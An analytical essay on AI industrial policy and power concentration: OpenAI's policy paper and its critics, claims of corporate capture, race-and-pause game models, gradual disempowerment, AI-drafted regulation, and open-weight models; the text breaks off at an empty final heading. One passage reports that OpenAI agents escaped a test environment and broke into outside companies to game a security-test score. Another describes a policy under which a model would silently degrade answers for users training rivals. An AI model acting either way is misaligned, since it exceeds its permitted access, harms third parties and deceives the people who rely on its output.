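In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper that is the clearest example so far of an AI developer proposing industrial policy. It covers the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform the smartest people. OpenAI argues that markets usually work well without much help, but that superintelligence will create risks and opportunities that existing institutions cannot manage. It compares the moment to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments responded to industrialisation with labour protections and public safety nets. The paper's three principles, quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, are to share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and "democratize access and agency". OpenAI also says regulation should not "entrench incumbents through regulatory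 capture".

OpenAI directs most of its requests to governments. It wants them to treat access to AI as they once treated literacy or electricity, and to use investment credits, subsidies or equity stakes to help pay for the power supply AI needs. It also proposes a narrow federal authority to speed up long-distance transmission lines. To help workers, governments would automatically expand unemployment and other benefits when job losses passed a set threshold. They would also encourage trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. They could pay for more of this by taxing capital gains, company profits or automated labour, and a public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. OpenAI also proposes audits of advanced models and a system for reporting incidents.

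In the paper, OpenAI asks less of companies. Their data centres should "pay their own way on energy" and bring local jobs and tax revenue. Employers should give workers a formal say in how they use AI. Developers of the most advanced models should give generously to charity and adopt structures such as the public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI had itself become a public benefit corporation six months earlier. Its own contribution was research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a workshop in Washington, as set out in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), its announcement of the paper. OpenAI called the ideas a starting point for discussion and had received more than 400 responses by June.

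Critics object first that the paper is inconsistent with OpenAI's record. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares it with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to regulation by a single state, or to the bill's details, rather than to its aims. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, cites an investigation by two campaign groups that found OpenAI and other large companies had also helped weaken the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, suspects that OpenAI favours audits because large developers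 can afford them more easily than small ones.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay by a self-described supporter of AI, also complains that OpenAI promises too little, since its paper doesn't specify how much extra tax the company would pay, or when. The essay likens the credits to "a coupon for their own store". It sees a reasonable case for public help with the power grid, but says OpenAI should openly call this a request for subsidy. It also rejects the comparison with the New Deal, because that came after decades of strikes and violence had forced employers to make concessions.

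Other readers thought better of the paper, including Gardels, who considers it more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. Goldman (2026) collected several mixed verdicts in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said OpenAI was right that governments were behind, but that the conversation should not "end with the same company that started it". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He thought such large social changes had no chance without serious political work, so proposing them merely gave cover for "regulatory nihilism".

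*Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, also objects to OpenAI's plan, warning that it would entangle business with government and that alarm about AI can benefit dominant firms. The institute would rather override excessive state regulation and make sure that data centres get enough power, which OpenAI would probably welcome too.

The most telling difference is between the proposals OpenAI had already worked on and the rest. Six months earlier, it had sent the White House a detailed request for help with electricity, naming the loan programmes and legal powers that officials could use. By contrast, the tax proposals have no rates, and the safety net has no thresholds. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that some of the ideas were good and that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing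 the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Two months later, Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores. The money came from Brockman and other donors, not from OpenAI, but it is hard to believe that Brockman, the company's president, was working against its real priorities.

### Takeover or uneasy partnership

The Climate and Community Institute gives three kinds of evidence for a corporate takeover of the American state. First, the government has made winning the AI race a national strategy and buys the industry's products, especially for the military and surveillance. Second, it has relaxed environmental rules and reshaped electricity supply around data centres. Third, it has left the companies with a great deal of cash through low taxes and subsidies. By the institute's count, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025.

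This is good evidence that the industry benefits, but weaker evidence that it is in command. Many of the tax rules apply to all large companies, so AI firms could use them without capturing the government. The institute also blames AI policy for delays in closing old coal, oil and gas plants. It says these delays could cost electricity customers $3 billion if the government extended them to every polluting plant due to retire. But Trump was promising to save coal long before the AI boom, and data centres may have given him a better excuse. In its subtitle, the institute says such building happens "when the interests of state and capital are aligned", which is different from claiming that the industry has taken over the state.

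Common Wealth describes the state and the AI companies as "frenemies", partners who need each other but also quarrel. The US government defends the companies abroad. In June 2026, for example, Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs if the European Union agreed on a common digital tax. At home, the government has taken a tenth of Intel and a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, and the Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign use of some of Anthropic's models. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds over misleading subscriptions. Google lost a case over its search monopoly, though the judge did not make it sell any part of its business.

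Common Wealth thinks the companies have more power than the government in this partnership, and the military is one example. Microsoft's active contracts with the Defense Department were worth about $1.5 billion in the 2025 financial year, against company revenue of about $282 billion in 2024. Microsoft could lose those contracts with little effect on its business, while the department would have much more trouble replacing a cloud service whose inner workings it cannot see. Common Wealth expects regulating the owners of these clouds to get harder as more of the government moves onto the same few services.

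But the companies also need things that only governments can provide, including permits, export licences and protection from foreign regulators. Common Wealth concedes that the US government could use electricity as a bargaining chip, and complains that the administration promised to expand the grid without asking for enough in return. That would be poor bargaining, but it does not prove that the government had no choice.

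### Where the industry lost

If AI companies had captured the state, we would expect them to win most of the decisions that matter to them, especially when they are united. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI laws made by individual states, as part of a budget bill. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state-by-state regulation, arguing that complying with many different laws would be difficult. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, whereas under capture we would have expected a narrow win for the companies or at least a close vote.

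The industry then got part of what it wanted from the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at limiting state AI laws. But an order can only direct federal agencies to challenge or penalise states, not repeal their laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway, and California had passed its own law on advanced AI, SB 53, a few months before. In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law that would override the states. The industry seems to have much more influence over the White House than over Congress, where members of both parties answer to voters who worry about AI.

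Local opposition to data centres has been a bigger defeat. The Climate and Community Institute counts 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that it helped to block or stall in 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) puts the figure at 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026 alone. State legislators have joined the opposition, and *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* reports that Republicans and Democrats introduced more than 300 data-centre bills in over 30 states in the first six weeks of the year. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, passed a law making large ones pay for the extra electricity capacity they need. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

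A theory of capture based only on money and expertise would not have predicted this, since town councils have far less of both than Meta. A theory that also considered how widely the losses are spread might have. Companies usually get their way when they gain a lot from a policy and everyone else loses a little. A tax exemption costs each resident of a state a few dollars a year, and few people notice. A data centre brings noise, construction and possibly higher electricity bills to one place, where people can fill a council meeting. Some of the blocked projects are only delayed, though, and others will move to places with less resistance. Meta's project in Louisiana kept growing throughout this period.

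Nvidia's fight over chip exports turned out differently. In 2025 the company first lost its Chinese sales of the H20, then won permission to sell the more powerful H200. Bloomberg Government reported that lawmakers also dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill. These outcomes roughly fit the idea of a captured government, but such a government would hardly have demanded a share of the revenue, held back most of the chips that companies wanted to send, or tightened its export rules again in November 2026.

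Of all the companies, Nvidia comes closest to Zingales's loop. It dominates its market, has increased its political spending, and has regained access to customers the government had cut off. But Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, has opposed it within the industry by pressing for tighter export controls. Export controls were among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). When companies with this much money want opposite policies, they can't all get their way, and officials have more room to choose.

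## The view that competition and AI systems themselves steer both

Louisiana gave in to Meta on tax to get a big data centre, while Beijing overruled ByteDance and Tencent on chips because it wanted a big Chinese chip industry. Both decisions served the growth of AI, even though business got its way only in the first case. Some people conclude that neither governments nor companies are fully choosing, because competition pushes them all to expand AI. On this view, industrial policy serves that expansion whatever officials and executives say it is for.

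The weaker version of this view is that each state and company would prefer to go slower but cannot risk doing so alone. The stronger version adds that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people's work, taxes and consent.

### A race that nobody can leave alone

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed the letter. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for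 safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

People who ask for a slowdown while racing are not necessarily insincere. Suppose that two countries, A and B, can each race or pause, with these payoffs (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
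| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

Now suppose that each country can inspect the other's data centres and will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 1 if inspectors catch it in time. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. Catching more than one in three is enough to make cheating the worse choice. A pause brings each country 2 more than a race does, so neither will pay more than 2 for the inspections that make it possible. Even with inspections,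 both countries may go on racing because neither wants to be the only one to pause, so somebody still has to get both to start.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition from a fuller model and adds a time limit. Countries keep adding compute during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted would catch up and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but less than six after a two-year pause. The monitoring needed to deter cheating therefore gets more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

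Gan's numbers are only illustrative because they depend on assumed payoffs, but the direction of the effect matters for industrial policy. A government that subsidises data centres today may be shortening any pause it could agree to later. Selling chips to a rival has a similar effect. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

Whether the actual AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and some models more or less assume the answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, but the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries.

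The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how much that term matters. In each round, two reckless players get 2 each and two careful players get 1 each, so both would do better to race if there were no danger. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Caution is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, although a player still gains in any single round by being reckless.

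*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend largely on how bad they think that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. If they think it fairly mild, both race. If they think it worse, both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. If they think it terrible, pausing is in each state's own interest. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think that there is little room for a pause at present, but that it is growing as fear of AI spreads.

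The race depends partly on what officials believe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that many American policymakers and think tanks see the contest with China as zero-sum and expect whoever first builds something like human-level AI to gain a lasting strategic advantage. If the American and Chinese governments both believe this, they will race even if it is false.

Critics of the industry reply that "the race made us do it" is an excuse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. Karpf was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside each AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Karpf points out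 that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Amodei's own conduct supports part of the criticism. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI temporarily paused its model training after a security incident in July 2026, as Axios reported. Companies can evidently take some precautions alone, at least when these cost little or do not last long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on what its developers and the societies around them decide to do. But he still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

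Governments have not behaved as if the race left them no choice, either. Washington let companies sell advanced chips to its main rival in return for a share of the revenue, and Beijing turned most of the chips away. A government desperate to win would probably have done neither. A defender of the weaker version could reply that Beijing was preparing for a longer race in which it would need its own chips. That is probably true, but it means that officials in Beijing decided how fast to go and what to compete for.

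### Gradual disempowerment

The stronger version does not need a race between two countries, though a race would speed it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and also have influence simply because the institutions need them. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.

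States need people too. Governments get most of their tax revenue from citizens' work, and they rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that rulers provided schools and extended political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot.

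Next, AI takes over much of this work. Earlier machines did narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work. A government could then raise most of its revenue from AI companies' profits, watch the population with fewer officers and run its offices with fewer clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Rentier states tax their citizens less, have less reason to listen to them, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

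Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may fall behind one that does not. This differs from a small group seizing power with AI's help, because the people at the top may also end up following advice they cannot check.

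Losses in one area then make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, companies that replace their workers can use the profits to influence laws. The obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, may backfire because it makes citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund has the same problem, since it would give people money but not necessarily bargaining power.

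In the milder outcome, people are well off and still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. In the worst outcome, people cannot get land, energy or food because AI systems use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major decisions, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that do not, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

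The argument explains well why people's bargaining power matters, but there is not much evidence that states have stopped needing people. Tax policy even suggests the opposite, since most American states exempt data centres from taxes and still depend on revenue from their residents, unlike an oil state, which depends on revenue from oil. But American growth already relies heavily on AI investment, and the Texas tax deals suggest that a government can attract a large investment that employs very few of its voters.

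Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between political systems. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over its companies.

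Defeats of data centres in American ballots and council meetings support this objection. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that officials gave way because they still needed those voters, as the argument predicts for now. They expect resistance to get harder later, when a state with advanced AI may be able to predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. If they are right, the time to resist is while governments still depend on human workers, and early resistance could also prove their prediction wrong.

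### AI as a fourth holder of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already hold power. It treats them as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. By its test, something is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, must respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Examples are a fraud detection system that freezes someone's bank account and software that rejects job applicants. Markets affect nearly everyone but fail the test, because prices come from many people's separate choices and not from one organised entity. An AI system has definite boundaries and outputs, so a regulator can deal with it as a distinct thing.

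Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that these systems are conscious or have intentions. They point out that courts came to treat corporations as legal persons for practical reasons, not because anyone thought companies had souls. The comparison is only partly convincing. A corporation owns property and has officers who pursue its aims, while a bank chooses its fraud detector, sets it up and can replace it. The customer cannot override the software, but the bank still seems to hold the power over the account. Calling the software an actor could help the bank avoid blame.

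The case is stronger when the institution can no longer manage without the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe organisations that redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, until removing it would be very disruptive, even though managers may still have the legal right to switch it off.

An AI system can hold power in this limited sense without goals of its own, but it needs goals to use the state. Control in the sense of Chin and colleagues also requires goals, so software that wrongly refuses people benefits affects their lives without controlling the government. Some AI agents do pursue goals that nobody authorized. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test, as Axios reported. But the agents weren't seeking a subsidy or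 a change in the law. For now, the claim that AI uses the state makes more sense as a claim about the effects of human incentives than about the goals of any AI system.

### AI in government policymaking

Governments have begun using AI to help make policy. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, according to ProPublica. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted it to take 30 days to turn an idea into a complete draft ready for review elsewhere in government. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

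The demonstration was less impressive than the plan. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. Another understood that staff would in future "proofread this machine product". Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one said it was "very much a marketing thing".

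The US Treasury has reported an AI tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents needed to repeal them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, proposed using AI to get rid of half of all federal regulations. Other agencies are developing tools to sort the public's comments on proposed rules. AI also helps administer policy. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention automated systems that approve or refuse social benefits.

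In the rulemaking cases, people had already decided that they wanted faster rules or fewer of them. They used AI for drafting and, at the Treasury, to help choose which rules to repeal. That choice matters because officials with little time may look only at the rules on the resulting list. But an agency still has to propose each change and respond to significant comments, or a court can strike the rule down. No AI system in these cases set a budget or decided which company would get a subsidy.

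This supports the most obvious objection to the stronger version, that people still set budgets and sign laws. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

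A signature means less, however, if the person signing cannot judge the document. Ascher warns that officials may simply approve what AI produces because they have too much to read or because confident, polished text makes them less careful. A government lawyer can check a draft rule against one court decision, but checking it against every relevant decision may take as long as doing the research from scratch. Ascher therefore wants agencies to use no more AI-generated text than their staff can properly review.

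The Department of Transportation, by contrast, lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, between Trump's return to office and ProPublica's report, and it planned to write rules faster. Neither AI nor competition with China forced the administration to cut those jobs, and a later administration could hire replacements. But rebuilding a staff of experts takes years, and Ascher expects the next administration to have a lot to do and even fewer people to do it, so it may also turn to AI.

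## The view that cheap and open access spreads power

The Department of Transportation planned to draft its rules with Google's Gemini. In most countries anyone with a phone can use Gemini too, including people who could never afford a lawyer. Some people inside and outside the industry conclude that AI will spread power instead of concentrating it. They argue that rich and poor people can use the same models, that the price of a given ability keeps falling, and that competition stops sellers from withholding that ability. Individuals and small firms can then do things that used to take a large organisation.

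OpenAI has officially adopted this view. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman contrasts a future in which a small group holds power with one in which many people share it. In its public policy agenda (2026), OpenAI promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

### The same models for rich and poor

A developer pays to train a model once. After that, each extra customer costs it only the computing they use, so it has good reason to sell the same model to as many people as possible. Marc Andreessen, the investor who helped to fund Leading the Future, stresses how widely AI is already available. According to his firm's summary of *How Marc Andreessen Actually Uses AI* (Andreessen and Halperin, 2025), half a billion people have access to "the world's best AI on their phone".

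More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Chatbots reached a billion users less than four years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, whereas the web took about 15 years. China alone had more than 700 million generative AI users by mid-2026, over half its population (People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人*, 2026).

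*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, estimates use in 37 countries, most of them fairly rich, from web traffic. The average share of the population visiting the three main chatbot sites rose from about 18 per cent in January 2025 to 28 per cent a year later. In Singapore the share reached 63 per cent. These figures leave out people who use only the apps, so the true shares are probably higher.

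Use is still far from equal. The UN panel found that adoption is far lower in poorer countries than in richer ones, and the OECD team found that only about 8 per cent of people aged 65 and over used the chatbots, against more than half of those aged 25 to 34. Income also matters among subscribers. Andreessen has said that consumer plans at $200 to $300 a month are working, according to TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen*, so some customers evidently want much more than a $20 plan provides.

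### Falling prices

The AI Corner quotes Altman as saying that "the price for a given level of intelligence" falls about tenfold a year once a developer has reached that level. Independent researchers also find that prices are falling rapidly, though most of their recent estimates put the rate below Altman's.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on standard tests in science, mathematics and programming by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the best-value models, and roughly half as fast among all models. The paper attributes about a threefold fall each year to better methods, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition.

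Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They estimated that the price of a token fell by 71 per cent a year from February 2024 to October 2026 for models with the same ability, speed and other features. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $29 in a year. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-value models, it would cost $10 to $20.

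Older estimates showed a faster fall in prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, once put it at between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the ability. Gundlach and colleagues think that such figures partly reflect an unusually fast early period. The figures also don't account for newer "reasoning" models generating many more tokens for the same question, so the price of a token can fall faster than the price of an answer.

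The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable ones rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halved in about 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models, while flagship prices showed no clear downward trend.

So the AI capabilities that become cheap are mostly last year's. They may be enough for someone who wants help with a medical bill, since the bill doesn't get harder to read when a better model comes out. They help a small firm less if a larger competitor is using the newest model. Falling prices let people do more for themselves, but don't necessarily give them more power relative to a rich rival.

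### Competition between sellers

A seller with no competitors could keep its prices high or refuse to serve some customers. Andreessen thinks a seller is unlikely to stay without competitors for long. He said in January 2026 that once somebody has proved that something can be done, others seem to catch up fairly easily, even "people with far less resources" (StationLM's *The a16z Show*). DeepSeek, which made R1 with funding from a Chinese hedge fund, fits this description.

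The OpenRouter data give Andreessen's view a good deal of support. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically faced a new rival of similar or greater ability more than once every two weeks. The median top model lost half its share of revenue within about 12 weeks of its launch period. A year after its launch, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o had fallen from 18 per cent of the marketplace's paid revenue to under 1 per cent.

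Sellers rarely responded by cutting prices. The developers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised theirs. Prices for a given ability fell because customers moved to new models that offered more for the money. On OpenRouter, customers can switch models by changing one line of text.

That makes these customers unusually mobile. The data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, or people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly. Competition protects people less if they never look at rival products, although they still benefit if their provider has to improve its model to keep other customers.

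Competition also seems better at holding down prices than at making developers release their models. Anthropic did not immediately release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too powerful, and the UN panel reports that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A rival may match such a model within months, but until then the original developer largely decides who can use it.

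### What individuals and small firms gain

Large organisations have long employed lawyers, programmers and accountants whom most people can't afford. A company with 50 lawyers gains little from one more source of legal advice, while a shopkeeper with none may gain a lot. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it explains how a technology available to everyone could still narrow the gap between large and small.

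Altman predicts "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses than we have ever seen" (TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*). In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, say the company's long-term aim is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. They expect a personal AGI to help people start businesses, understand legal decisions and make scientific discoveries. Andreessen's firm says small bakeries are already ahead of America's largest companies in adopting AI.

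There is less evidence for this than for the fall in prices. The boom is a forecast, and most people seem to use AI for fairly modest tasks. In the Chinese figures, 76 per cent of users used AI to answer questions, and about a third used it to produce work summaries, minutes or slides. The OECD team put the average chatbot visit at just over five and a half minutes. Andreessen's firm itself asks why most people use AI to write emails while only some use it "to build empires".

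Altman admits he expected much more disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, which reached American homes unevenly and took time to change how people lived. If the comparison holds, how people first use AI is a poor guide to how they will eventually use it. But large companies will also be learning to use it, and they can pay for more use of the best models.

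### Mainframes and personal computers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares AI to computers in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. Computers once looked like a technology for large organisations, and then millions of people bought their own.

In the 1960s, companies such as IBM made large, expensive computers called mainframes. Many people on the left hated them and saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. In the 1970s, a group of Californian hobbyists shared some of the left's distrust of authority but loved the technology. They thought computers could free people if the machines became small and cheap enough for individuals to own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak compares today's AI systems to mainframes because they are large, expensive and increasingly part of military work.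 He thinks people who refuse to engage with AI give up their chance to shape it.

Barak admits that the comparison fails in an important way. Computers were getting smaller in the 1970s, but AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, because developers improve them largely by adding compute, data and power. He worries that the few parties who can afford them could capture all the economic value, and that concentrated power may be the "default path".

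The data support his view. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Andreessen expects today's chip shortage to give way to cheap and plentiful AI chips within five years. But chip performance per dollar already rises by about 49 per cent a year, and developers have increased their use of compute much faster.

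Barak replies that technology does not determine who holds power, because people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. He works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, but notes that American governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away too much liberty. He therefore opposes putting a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI system in charge, writing that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He also doubts that a centralised system would later give up its power, which makes how people build AI now especially important.

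The essay makes a good case that concentration is avoidable, but it is less helpful on how to avoid it, since it names no law or institution that would do so. Falling hardware costs helped the hobbyists of the 1970s, but hardware costs for the most advanced AI are rising, which makes it harder to decentralise.

A subscription also gives its user less control than a personal computer does. The owner of an Apple II could keep using it whatever Apple decided. A chatbot subscriber depends on the provider, more like someone in the 1960s who rented time on a distant mainframe through a terminal. Altman describes a future closer to the mainframe, with intelligence as a utility like electricity or water, in which "people buy it from us on a meter" (Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter*). OpenAI could serve everyone in that future and still set the terms. The Decoder's *Sam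 Altman outlines five principles* observes that he offers people access without presenting a variety of competing providers as an alternative.

### Open-weight models as a way out

An open-weight model is the nearest thing in AI to a personal computer, since users can run it on their own machines or through any company willing to host it. It does not have to be the best model available to be useful. The first personal computers were much weaker than mainframes, and people found plenty of uses for them.

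An open-weight model limits what other sellers can charge, even to customers who never use it. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that an open-weight model does almost as well for $2. The developer keeps only the customers who think the extra quality is worth $8. Since any company with the right chips can host the open model, no host can easily charge much more than its costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models dominated the low and middle price ranges on a test of advanced science questions, although closed models still scored highest.

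Open weights also protect users whom a company or government wants to cut off. When the US Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign use of some of Anthropic's models, customers abroad could have kept working with a downloaded model, though usually one a few months to a year behind the best.

This protection depends on developers continuing to publish new models, because a downloaded copy falls further behind with each new release elsewhere. TechRadar reports that most large Chinese AI companies publish open-weight models, while OpenAI has released two and Anthropic none. Barak complains that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models. For now, a customer's best defence against an American company may depend on Chinese developers, who could stop publishing if their government or investors wanted them to.

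### Open research

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks people must also be able to take part in the research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a few companies let them. Training a new leading model now costs billions of dollars, and universities that produced many of the original ideas have little access to the results.

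Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. He objects less to the policy than to the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". The episode also counts against the claim that competition stops sellers from holding AI back, since the policy was aimed at potential competitors. However, public criticism from researchers, and perhaps the fear of losing customers, did get Anthropic to drop it.

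Konwinski wants a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough compute, models and technical support to do advanced work. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but argues that more researchers should therefore look for mistakes, as they do in medicine and aviation. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards methods the companies have overlooked.

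He points to the internet as a precedent. Telecommunications and computing companies had good reason to build closed networks, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems on which anyone could build without asking permission. The precedent is encouraging but limited. An open protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas each new generation of advanced AI needs another enormous training run. Google, Amazon and Meta also became dominant despite building on open protocols. A commons would probably do more to keep outside experts informed and independent than to break up the market.

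### Government control as the greater danger

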